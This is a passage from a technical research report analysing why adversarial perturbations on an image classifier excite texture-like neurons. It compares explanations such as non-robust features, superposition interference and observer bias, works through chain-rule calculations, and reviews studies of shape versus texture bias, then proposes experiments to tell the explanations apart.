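A non-robust feature is useful for classification, but an attacker can make it misleading. Say a feature averages +0.5 on armadillos and −0.5 on other images, so its usefulness is 0.5. If an attacker can shift it by 0.8 in the wrong direction on any image, its usefulness falls to −0.3, and the feature now points to the wrong class. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns non-robust features along with robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues support this with networks that learned from perturbations alone and still classified ordinary photographs well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful.

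This account can explain the panda only by assuming that the fragile armadillo pattern happens to excite the same neuron that responds to visible scales. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, and nothing in the definition implies that they look like scales.

The definitions also count some neurons as useful non-robust features even though their fragile part carries no information. For example, a neuron might respond both to real scales, a robust clue, and to a faint pattern that has nothing to do with armadillos. The neuron as a whole is useful and an attacker can reverse it, so it fits the definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this loophole, but reply that networks trained on such empty patterns would have failed on ordinary photographs, and theirs did not. That is a good reply for perturbations in general, but it doesn't show whether neuron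 223 is such a case. Ilyas and colleagues also say that their results do not exclude other causes, and cite attacks that another researcher built without using any non-robust features.

### Features get in one another's way

A layer of 832 neurons can store more than 832 features if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. Its price is interference, the false activation of one feature by others whose directions overlap with it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature *j* as

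reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features *i*

where aᵢ is how active feature *i* is and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. On ordinary photographs few features are active at once, so the sum is small. An attacker can make many of them slightly active together.

Suppose the "scales" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 other features. Raising one of them by 0.5 adds only 0.025 to the scales reading. A network can learn to hide such errors by subtracting a small constant, say 0.3. But raising all 40 adds 1.0, which leaves a scales reading of 0.7 after the subtraction, even with no scales in the picture. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that this can repeat in each layer, with one layer's false activations feeding the next. They think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson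 and colleagues make the weaker claim that it is enough to cause them but not necessary.

This explanation accounts well for the odd neurons that Das and colleagues found, such as those for spider legs and car hoods in the attack on snakes. It accounts less well for a set of neurons that all seem to respond to armadillo skin, since overlap alone should produce a more mixed set. But the overlaps need not be random. In the image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, classes that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog", had directions closer together. If the direction for armadillos lies near the one for scales for the same reason, interference would also excite neurons whose labels fit the target class.

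### Observers pick the neurons with fitting names

Or the attack may move neurons of every kind, and people report the ones whose names suit the target. In the worked example in *Massif*, a fictional analyst called Hailey turns to mixed5a because three of the excited neurons there look like armadillo skin. She chose the layer for that resemblance, so finding it there is no surprise. When she traces "bumpy texture" back to the four neurons that feed it, only one has a texture label, "granular texture". The other three are labelled "black circle", "spider legs" and "a white hairy dog's face".

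A texture label also does not necessarily mean that the network uses the neuron only for texture. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, describe a neuron in AlexNet that Network Dissection labels "spiralled", a texture, although the network uses it to recognise clocks and cars by shape and other things by texture. A count of excited texture neurons would include this neuron even when it was responding to shape.

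### How far each neuron should move

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is that a tiny perturbation can fool a classifier because many small changes add up. It does not show which neurons inside the network change most. A short calculation, done for this report, shows this for small perturbations using only the chain rule.

Take one layer, and let aᵢ be the activation of neuron *i* and wᵢ the amount by which the armadillo logit rises when aᵢ rises by 1. In mixed5b, wᵢ is the fixed weight if aᵢ is the neuron's average activation. The pixel gradient ∇aᵢ lists how much the neuron responds to a slight change in each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

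change in neuron i ≈ ∇aᵢ · δ

change in logit ≈ Σ wᵢ (∇aᵢ · δ) = g · δ, where g = Σ wᵢ ∇aᵢ

Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the logit rises most if δ points in the same direction as *g* and uses the whole budget, so δ = ε g / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of *g*. Each neuron then changes by

Δaᵢ = ε (∇aᵢ · g) / ‖g‖

Writing out the product shows what the change depends on:

∇aᵢ · g = wᵢ ‖∇aᵢ‖² + Σ wⱼ (∇aᵢ · ∇aⱼ), summed over all other neurons *j*

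A neuron's activation therefore changes a lot if the neuron has a large weight for the class, if its gradient is large, or if its gradient overlaps with those of other neurons that contribute to the class score. These three factors correspond to the recognition, ease and interference explanations.

Here is an example with three pixels, three neurons and ε = 0.5.

| Neuron | Weight for "armadillo" | Pixel gradient | Change in activation | Added to the logit |
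| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scales | 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Outline | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Brown bird | 0 | (3, 0, 1) | 1.34 | 0 |

The direction is g = 1 × (4, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (4, 2, 0), which has length √20 ≈ 4.47. Scaling it to length 0.5 gives the perturbation (0.447, 0.224, 0). The scales neuron rises by 4 × 0.447 = 1.79, and the other two changes are calculated the same way. The logit rises by 2.24.

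The class gives "outline" twice the weight of "scales", yet "scales" moves eight times as far because its gradient is four times as long. "Brown bird" rises by 1.34, although the class gives it zero weight, because it responds strongly to the first pixel, which the attacker raises to excite the scales neuron. An observer who ranked the neurons by excitation would put scales first, the bird second and the outline last, and might wrongly conclude that the network identifies armadillos mainly by their scales and counts bird features as evidence for the class.

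If the attacker instead targets a class with weight 0 for scales, 2 for outline and 1 for brown bird, then g = (3, 2, 1). The scales neuron rises by 1.60, nearly as much as before, even though its weight for this class is 0. If a long gradient or a large overlap is responsible, the excitation should hardly depend on the target.

How easy a neuron is to move also depends on the type of budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker moves the first two pixels by 0.5 each, and the changes become 2, 0.5 and 1.5. "Scales" now moves four times as far as "outline". An ℓ∞ budget favours neurons whose gradients spread over many pixels, as those of texture neurons may. Comparisons of neurons therefore need to specify the type of budget.

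In a real attack, unlike in the example, minimising the loss also means lowering the probability of "panda". In the formula, this replaces wᵢ with the neuron's weight for "armadillo" minus its average weight over all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. If the network is almost certain of "panda", this is close to the armadillo weight minus the panda weight. The attack can therefore increase a neuron's activation just because its weight for "panda" is negative. Xu and colleagues measured both effects by dividing perturbations into small squares and removing one square at a time. Some squares mostly lowered the score of the true class, and others mostly raised the target's. In an attack from "badger" to "computer", most squares raised the target's score.

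Stevinson and colleagues prove a closely related result for networks with two linear layers. The best ℓ2 perturbation for moving an input from one class to another is the sum of the first layer's gradients, each multiplied by the difference between the two class weights. This is the formula for *g* with the adjusted weights. In small networks of this kind, PGD's perturbations pointed close to the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

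### Where the calculation breaks down

InceptionV1 is not a two-layer linear network. The calculation follows a straight line from the original image, and three things bend that line.

ReLU is the first source of error in the formula. When ReLU holds a neuron at zero, the neuron's gradient is also zero, so the formula predicts no change. If the inputs of "brown bird" add up to −1 on a panda and the attack raises that sum by 1.34, the neuron ends at 0.34, but the formula gives 0. ReLU also stops a neuron's activation from falling below zero, even when the formula predicts a negative value.

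PGD also takes many steps. A neuron that becomes active partway through the attack starts to contribute to *g*, and the attack may then increase its activation further. The total change is the sum of these steps, each computed from its own gradients, so the final perturbation can point in a quite different direction from the first step.

The remaining problem is that in layers further from the output, such as mixed5a, a neuron's weight wᵢ is itself a gradient, and it changes whenever a neuron in mixed5b switches on or off. Weights that are correct for the clean panda image may therefore be wrong for the attacked one.

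The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten class scores of a digit classifier as they moved one image along the gradient sign, and the plots consisted of a few long straight pieces. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear model. So the deep network behaves at least partly like a linear one.

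Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the core assumption of the linear explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions, and they found an exact method for listing every region that a straight line crosses. The original image and its attacked version were in different regions, and the line between them usually crossed more regions than a random line of the same length. These crossings matter because the gradient changed along the line, differing from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption is false.

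Sotoudeh and Thakur's networks were small classifiers of digits and tiny photographs, and the one-step attack still fooled them. The first gradient is evidently accurate enough to find an attack but not to predict its exact effect. For InceptionV1, the formula gives at best a rough ranking of neurons, which can be checked against measured changes at a small ε and a larger one. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks, so the formula should fit such networks better.

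### Which explanations can hold together

The calculation shows why the explanations about recognition, ease and interference can all be true at once. In the example, they all apply to the same three neurons, and the question is how much each contributes.

The overlap term covers more than interference, though. Two neurons' gradients can overlap because the network represents unrelated features with too few neurons, or because both neurons respond to a shared feature, such as the colour brown. Das and colleagues' remark that armadillos and brown birds look alike would be correct in the second case but irrelevant in the first. Measuring the overlap doesn't show which case applies.

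The account based on fragile patterns is compatible with most of the others because it describes the data, while they describe the network. The scales neuron could be a useful non-robust feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. In Gorton and Lewis's interpretation of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, training on perturbations works because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits.

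Under the explanation about observers, the scales neuron's activation does rise, but texture neurons don't rise more than other neurons do. If that is right, the other explanations have no texture effect to explain. The explanation could also be partly right, if texture neurons do rise more than others but by less than the published examples suggest.

### What each explanation predicts

Four changes to the experiment help distinguish the explanations. The simplest is to change the target class. According to the calculation, almost every explanation allows some change in the ranking, so this control needs to measure the size of the target-specific part.

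Another test is to repeat the attack on an adversarially trained network, one that learned from attacked images with their correct labels. Chen and colleagues trained GoogLeNet this way and tested it on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. Among the pictures labelled as one of the two objects, the label matched the surface 75% of the time for the standard network and 34% for the adversarially trained one. If attacks excite texture neurons because the class depends on texture, they should excite them less in the second network. But that network also had 34% more texture neurons by Network Dissection's count, so a list of its excited neurons would contain more textures by chance. It is also much less accurate on ordinary photographs (44% against 70%), so a fair comparison uses only images that both networks classify correctly. Even then, the test separates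 the explanations poorly, because three of them predict that the scales neuron's activation will rise less in the adversarially trained network at the same attack budget.

Cutting the perturbation into patches, shuffling them and adding the result back to the same panda image better distinguishes the texture explanation from the interference explanation. A perturbation that works by adding texture should still work if the patches are larger than the texture's pattern, because a texture has no fixed place in an image. Interference depends on many features being active in the right proportions at the same spot, and shuffling should disrupt those proportions.

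The last change is ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero. The attacker should then rerun the attack on the altered network, because the original attack may have depended on the ablated neuron, while a new one could succeed without it. It is equally important to test the altered network on photographs of real armadillos, because the explanations also make different predictions for those.

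| Explanation | Another target class | Adversarially trained network | Shuffled perturbation | Texture neurons ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The class depends on texture | Scales rise for scaly targets and much less for others | Texture neurons rise less, shape neurons more | Scales and the armadillo logit still rise | The attack needs a much larger budget, and the network misses more real armadillos |
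| Texture neurons are easy to move | The same texture neurons rise for most targets | The lead of texture neurons shrinks | Texture neurons still rise more than others | The attack loses a cheap route; real armadillos suffer only if the neurons have large weights |
| Useful but fragile patterns | Different neurons rise, following the target | All neurons rise less, unless a larger budget adds visible armadillo parts | The effect survives if the patterns are small and local | Both the attack and the recognition of real armadillos get worse |
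| Interference | A different jumble rises, much of it unlike the target | Fewer unrelated neurons rise | Most of the excitation disappears | Little changes while many overlapping neurons remain |
| Observers pick fitting names | Someone finds fitting names for any target | Texture neurons appear in proportion to their share of the layer | No prediction | No more effect than ablating equally active neurons picked at random |

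## How to test whether the classifier recognises the target class by its texture

If an attack towards "armadillo" excites scales neurons because the network recognises armadillos by their skin, the network should do badly on images of real armadillos with the skin pattern removed. An attack towards a class that the network recognises by outline should also excite fewer texture neurons. Testing these predictions requires a measure of how much a network relies on texture, and researchers have two. One method puts two cues in conflict in a single image and records which of them the network's answer matches. The other weakens one cue at a time and records how much accuracy the network loses. The two methods have given nearly opposite results for ordinary convolutional networks, partly because researchers disagree about whether features such as scales count as texture.

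### A cat with an elephant's skin

Robert Geirhos and five co-authors devised the cue-conflict test for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to keep the outlines of one picture and repaint it with the surface patterns of another, giving a cat an elephant's skin, for example. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, clock and bottle. The texture pictures showed patches of skin or fur or, for man-made things, many copies of the object side by side. The researchers used only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

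For the cat in elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Any other answer drops out of the score:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People gave the shape answer 95.9% of the time. GoogLeNet, the network in the panda experiments, gave it 31.2% of the time, and ResNet-50 22.1%.

Local patterns are enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos's group tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fit together. Its top five answers included the correct class for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. The group then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local patterns no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on those images gave the shape answer 81% of the time, so the texture bias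 comes from the training photographs, not the network's design. InceptionV1 learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so for years these results were the best reason to expect it to recognise armadillos by their armour.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Tom Burgert, Oliver Stoll, Paolo Rota and Begüm Demir raise three objections, one of which is that the texture pictures contained more than texture. A boat repainted with a texture made from chairs also has the chairs' colours and pieces of their outlines, and the network may be responding to those.

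Geirhos's group had defined texture broadly, as any region whose statistics are the same throughout. By that definition, one bottle is an object but many bottles side by side are a texture. Pieces of chair can therefore count as textures, and the objection is mostly about the word "texture". The objection still has some force, because people often could not identify the textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 88 people name the shape or the texture class in images from the test. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

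Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already tested this by painting the background of the cue-conflict images white. The shape share of an unchanged ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size. Shrinking the object raises the shape share because its area, which carries the texture, falls faster than the length of its outline. In a separate experiment with simple synthetic images, their networks tended to classify by whichever cue covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour.

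This is the most serious of the three objections, because the score depends heavily on how much texture the experimenter puts in the picture. It weakens the panda explanation less, because in a photograph of an armadillo, too, the armour covers far more pixels than the outline does.

The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which Burgert and colleagues think may have biased their answers towards shape. Even if so, the networks' scores would not change.

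Kim and colleagues add that a ratio doesn't show how often a network's answer matches either cue. A network whose answer matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the answer matched the shape in about 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in about 21%. The published percentages come from a choice among the test's 16 categories, where the answer matches one of the two cues more often. Even there, the answer of Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-50 matched the shape or texture in only 65.8% of the unmodified images, and the score leaves out the rest.

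Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict images with clean pictures of ten classes that people know by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they know by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The texture preference of a ResNet-50 was 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the shapes and textures come from different classes, so the 0.49 means that the network recognises brain coral by its texture about as well as it recognises a clock by its shape. It doesn't show how the network recognises an animal that has both a distinctive texture and a distinctive shape.

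### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicting cues. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. To break up an object's global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. To break up local shape, meaning the form of its parts, they used a 6 by 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide. They made the fourth version greyscale. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second and then chose a category by name. The networks classified the same images. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

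| | Texture weakened | Global shape broken up | Local shape broken up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training recipe | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The ordinary ResNet50 performed about as well without texture as without global shape, and did badly only when the shuffling broke up local shape. If it recognised objects from patches of skin or fur alone, shuffling squares large enough to hold such patches should have done little harm. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance considerably.

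Several details of the design affect the results. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet50 already classified very confidently, so each probably contains several good clues, and losing one has little effect. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the filter reduced a ResNet50 to 62% of its accuracy on average, and the 6 by 6 shuffle reduced it to 24%. The main experiment also counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues took the network's top answer instead, the ordinary ResNet50 kept 36% without local shape and 84% without texture.

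Shuffling also leaves visible lines where the squares meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the ordinary ResNet50's score to 0.54, while shuffling reduced it to 0.07. The lines therefore account for a sizeable part, but not most, of what looks like reliance on local shape.

The filter, by contrast, removes too little. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a nearly identical setting left about half of the fine detail in the image. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed more by smoothing each image in 16,384 small steps that spread colour along edges but hardly across them. To keep only texture, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same image. A ResNet101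 classified 98.9% of the originals correctly, 84.8% of the texture-only images and 32.6% of the smoothed, shape-only images. Inception v3, a later relative of the panda network, scored 99.0%, 66.8% and 48.8%.

One removal experiment found little reliance on texture and another found a lot. Heinert and colleagues' ranking of 43 networks from shape-biased to texture-biased closely matched the cue-conflict ranking (rank correlation 0.905). Their cells were about as large as Burgert and colleagues' squares, so the size of the pieces does not explain the difference in results. The strength of the smoothing probably explains much of it, and the straight grid lines, the 50% threshold and the way the networks were trained may also contribute.

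There is a little direct evidence for InceptionV1, the panda network. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that lets a user alter a three-dimensional model of a dog and watch the network's neurons respond. Removing the dog's fur texture changed the network's answer to "piggy bank" and lowered the activity of two neurons that respond to dogs. Morphing the dog's surface into a cat's produced a cat answer even with the shape unchanged, while morphing only the shape did not. The network still answered with a dog breed after the picture was cut into a 7 by 7 grid and shuffled. By the paper's count, 90 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so almost any leftover fur could lead to one. The tests used a single scene, but all three manipulations suggest that InceptionV1 relies on surface patterns.

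### Whether scales are texture or local shape

In all of these experiments, ordinary networks could recognise objects without much of their outline but needed small patterns. The papers differ on what to call these patterns. The name matters a great deal when the target class is a scaly animal, because scales could count as either texture or small shapes.

Armadillo armour is a texture under the definition that Geirhos's group used, because its statistics are the same across the body, even though each scale has its own shape. It is also a texture for Kim and colleagues, who define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of different sizes and shape as structure that doesn't repeat. Burgert and colleagues count repeated patterns and fine surface detail as texture but contours of parts as shape, so the pattern of scales could count as texture and the contour of each scale as shape.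 *Network Dissection*, which labels neurons automatically, takes its texture words from the dataset of *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013). That paper calls such words subjective and dependent on both the object and the person judging it.

The more serious problem is that scales could survive both of Burgert and colleagues' manipulations. The filter keeps the grooves between scales as edges if they are dark enough, and shuffling leaves the scales intact if several fit into a square 37 pixels wide. A network that relied only on scales might then lose little accuracy in either condition, so the results would not show that it relied on them.

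Burgert and colleagues' findings therefore count against one version of the recognition explanation, in which the network depends on the fine grain of the skin. The network could still depend on small outlined scales, which Burgert and colleagues might well class as local shape. A more direct test would use crops from the middle of an armadillo's body that don't show the body's outline. If the armadillo logit rises steadily as a crop includes more scales, and shuffling the scales makes no difference, the network uses them as texture in the broad sense. If one large, clear scale raises the logit as much as twenty scales do, the network uses a local shape.

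There is also some evidence that classifiers don't associate scales alone with any particular animal. For *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024), Blaine Hoak and Patrick McDaniel measured which objects a ResNet50 associated with pictures of 47 kinds of texture. It strongly associated honeycombed pictures with "honeycomb" (0.731) and striped pictures with "zebra" (0.381), but its strongest associations for scaly pictures were "honeycomb" (0.135), "tile roof" (0.071) and "wool" (0.061). They listed "scaly" among the associations they had expected but did not find. The pictures may not look much like armadillo skin, and InceptionV1 may differ from ResNet50, but the result makes it less safe to assume that exciting a general scales neuron does much to raise the score for "armadillo".

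### Linking textures to classes in real photographs

Hoak and McDaniel later tried to measure texture reliance on ordinary photographs. For this, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, ran 362,880 synthetic texture images of 56 kinds through a ResNet50 and seven other networks. They scored the link between texture *i* and class *j* as

link(i, j) = P(j given i) × (1 − Hᵢ) × P(i given j) × (1 − Hⱼ)

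P(j given i) is the share of images of texture *i* that the network puts in class *j*. P(i given j) is the share of texture images put in class *j* that show texture *i*. Suppose the network calls 60% of striped images zebras, and 80% of the images it calls zebras are striped. The product of the two shares is then 0.48. The H terms are entropies, which measure how widely the answers are spread. They lower the score if the network also puts striped images in many other classes or calls images of many other textures zebras.

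This first stage shows that a texture alone can produce a confident classification. The network classified more than 25,000 of the images, about 7%, with over 96% confidence, although they contained no object. This does not show that the network needs the texture when an object is present.

Hoak and colleagues assigned a texture to each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, choosing the texture for which the network's typical output probabilities were closest to those for the photograph. Networks were much more accurate on photographs with the usual texture for their class than on the others, with a difference of up to 66%. In a separate collection of 7,500 photographs that networks confidently misclassify, over 90% had a texture that was not the usual one for the true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture explains these mistakes.

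The conclusion doesn't follow, because the texture labels come from the network's own predictions, so a misclassified photograph tends to receive the texture of the wrong class. Suppose a network classifies 35 of 50 armadillo photographs as "armadillo" and the other 15 as "tile roof". The method labels the 35 with the texture that goes with "armadillo", say "scaly", and the 15 with the texture that goes with "tile roof", say "grooved". "Scaly" is then the usual texture for armadillos, and the network is right on every scaly photograph and wrong on every grooved one. This gap in accuracy would appear even if the network had recognised the 35 armadillos by their ears.

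Hoak and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. Ten graduate students each chose among four textures for 200 photographs and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". For some snakes the students chose "swirly", apparently because of the coiled body, while the method chose "flecked", which fits the pattern of the scales. So the labels have some connection with what is in the pictures, but the students' agreement cannot remove the circularity. Labels from people who haven't seen the network's answers, or from a separate texture classifier, would remove it. Hoak and colleagues decided against a separate classifier because they wanted to know how the network itself interprets textures.

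### Ranking the target classes by their dependence on texture

A better test of the panda explanation would compare many target classes. If attacks excite texture neurons because the target class depends on texture, then the more a class depends on texture, the more texture neurons an attack towards it should excite. For each class *t*, filter the texture out of real photographs and compute the loss:

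T(t) = 1 − (accuracy on filtered photographs of t) / (accuracy on the originals)

If the network recognises 40 of 50 alligators before filtering and 12 afterwards, T is 0.70. If it recognises 40 hourglasses before and 34 afterwards, T is 0.15. Burgert and colleagues ran a version of this test on a ResNet50 for all 1,000 classes. The classes they name as unusually dependent on texture include two scaly animals, the American alligator and the sidewinder rattlesnake, along with the stingray and the bath towel. Armadillos are not among these examples.

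ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. That would make the middle of a full ranking unreliable, and it is safer to compare perhaps 40 classes from each end. The filter also flattens the background, which could make a class look dependent on its own texture when the network is using grass or water. Painting the background white first, as Wolff and Wolff did, would reduce the problem. The filter and the stronger smoothing method give such different results that the comparison should include only classes that rank high under both or low under both.

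The neurons need to be measured with the same filter as the classes. If a person labels a neuron "scales" and counts it as a texture neuron, but the filter leaves scales in place, the class ranking and the neuron labels rest on different definitions of texture. One solution is to filter the photographs that most activate each neuron, record how far the neuron's activation falls, and count the neurons with the largest falls as texture neurons, regardless of their labels.

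Next, attack the same photographs towards each target with the same ℓ2 budget, and keep only the photographs on which every attack succeeded. The photographs should come from several original classes. If they were all of pandas, which are furry, each attack would also have to lower the panda logit, and this may suppress fur neurons. For each target, list the 83 mixed5a neurons (10% of the layer) whose activations rise most relative to their normal range, and count the texture neurons among them. If 100 of the layer's 832 neurons are texture neurons, about 10 would be on the list by chance. The counts below are invented to show how to interpret the results.

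| Texture neurons among the top 83, targets that depend on texture | Same count, targets that depend on shape | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 10 | The excitation follows the class's dependence on texture |
| 22 | 22 | Texture neurons rise whatever the target is |
| 10 | 10 | There is no texture effect to explain |

An intermediate result, such as 22 and 16, would mean that dependence on texture accounts for part of the excess.

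The sample should include one class from each family of similar classes. If ten of the texture-dependent targets are snakes, they probably share the same scale neurons and amount to little more than one observation.

The clearest evidence against the explanation would be that the activation of texture neurons rises as much in attacks towards "hourglass" or "clock" as in attacks towards "alligator". An attack towards "alligator" that mainly excited neurons for eyes and teeth would also count against it. If the counts instead followed the ranking, that would be good evidence for the explanation, although a third property could still cause both. For instance, texture-dependent classes might be mostly animals, and attacks towards animals could excite neurons for fur and skin together with neurons for other animal parts.

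A flat result would rule out class dependence as the reason attacks excite texture neurons, but not the claim that the network uses texture to recognise the class. An attack can work through neurons that matter little for real photographs of the class, so the network could recognise alligators by their scales while attacks towards "alligator" mostly excite other neurons.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Hoak and colleagues leave deliberately crafted attacks for future work. In the closest observation, a user of Sietzen and colleagues' tool attacked InceptionV1 to make it classify a rendered fire truck as a badger. As the attack grew stronger, neurons related to cats became more active, although the picture contained no animal. In an adversarially trained version of the network, they hardly changed. The neurons' activity did shift towards the target class here, but the example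 covers only two neurons and one scene, and nobody separated neurons that respond to fur from those that respond to faces. Burgert and colleagues' code for removing cues and the code for the panda attacks are both public, and they provide most of what the full test needs.

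## How to test whether texture neurons are easier to excite than others

An attack might excite scales neurons just because they are easy to excite, whatever class the attacker targets. One can test this without a target class by measuring how far a small change in the pixels can raise each neuron's activation.

### Measuring ease

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, needed a scale on which to compare artificial neurons with the brain cells of monkeys. For one neuron *i* and one photograph *x*, they search for the perturbation within the budget that changes the activation most:

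sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |aᵢ(x + δ) − aᵢ(x)|

They average this over many photographs and divide by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the neuron's activation over clean photographs:

ease of neuron i = average of sᵢ(x, ε) / σᵢ

An ease of 3 means the attacker can change the neuron's activation by three times its usual variation. In the panda example, only increases matter, so the absolute value is unnecessary.

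For a small ℓ2 budget ε, the largest change in activation is about ε‖∇aᵢ‖, so the ease is about ε‖∇aᵢ‖/σᵢ. Dividing by the natural variation σᵢ can reverse a ranking based on gradient length alone. In the earlier three-pixel example, the scales neuron had a gradient of length 4 and the outline neuron one of length 1. Suppose σᵢ across photographs is 4 for the scales neuron and 0.5 for the outline neuron. With ε = 0.5, the ease is 0.5 for the scales neuron and 1.0 for the outline neuron, so the outline neuron is easier to excite.

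Dividing the rise in a neuron's activation by its standard deviation would make neurons that respond to rare objects look easy to excite. For example, an object neuron that reaches 10 on one photograph in a hundred and stays at 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 1. A texture neuron that reaches 10 on half of all photographs and stays at 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of 5. If an attacker can raise either one from 0 to 10, the object neuron gets an ease of 10 and the texture neuron an ease of 2, although the attack drove both exactly to their natural peak. A sensible precaution is to also report the rise divided by the neuron's activation on its strongest ordinary photographs, say the top 0.1%. Both neurons score about 1 on that scale.

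### Why texture neurons might score high

The best argument concerns contrast. Picture a neuron that adds up *n* pixel values, with plus signs where a pattern is light and minus signs where it is dark. If the pattern appears with contrast A, meaning that each pixel is A lighter or darker than the average, the neuron's activation is n·A. Across photographs the contrast varies with a standard deviation of σ_A, so the activation varies by n·σ_A. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can add the same pattern at contrast ε, which raises the activation by n·ε. So

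ease = n·ε / (n·σ_A) = ε / σ_A

If ε is 2/255 (about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1), and a fine pattern usually varies by 0.02 and a large outline by 0.2, their eases are 0.39 and 0.039. The fine pattern is ten times easier to fake because ε is a larger fraction of its usual variation.

Natural images have less contrast at fine scales. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports the average spectra of small photographs, in which most of the strength is in gradual changes across the image. The researchers also trained ImageNet networks on photographs stripped of everything except the finest detail. This detail was so faint that they had to amplify it to make it visible, yet the networks classified over 50% of the images correctly. So convolutional networks can learn to use patterns that people hardly see. But these networks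 had nothing else to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show how heavily an ordinary network depends on such patterns.

The contrast argument applies to fine, faint patterns, but many textures are neither fine nor faint. Zebra stripes, for example, have very strong contrast, so by this reasoning a stripe neuron should be hard to excite. A neuron for scales with dark grooves between them might be too.

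People also argue that a repeated pattern can use every pixel. If an attacker changes each of InceptionV1's 150,528 input values by 2/255, the total ℓ2 change is

(2/255) × √150,528 ≈ 3.0

An outline that covers 2% of the values allows a total change of only 0.43 under the same limit per pixel, about a seventh of what texture allows. This difference doesn't by itself make texture neurons easier to excite, because the number of pixels cancels out of the formula for ease. A neuron that reads more pixels gains more from the attack, but its activation also varies more across ordinary photographs.

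The cancellation is complete only if the pattern has the same contrast everywhere in a photograph. Suppose instead that a neuron's average activation covers 49 positions whose natural contributions vary independently. Their sum then naturally varies 7 times as much as a single position's contribution (the square root of 49), but an attacker who works on all the positions at once can shift it 49 times as far. Relative to its natural variation, the neuron is therefore seven times easier to excite than one that covers a single position. Real surfaces fall between these two cases.

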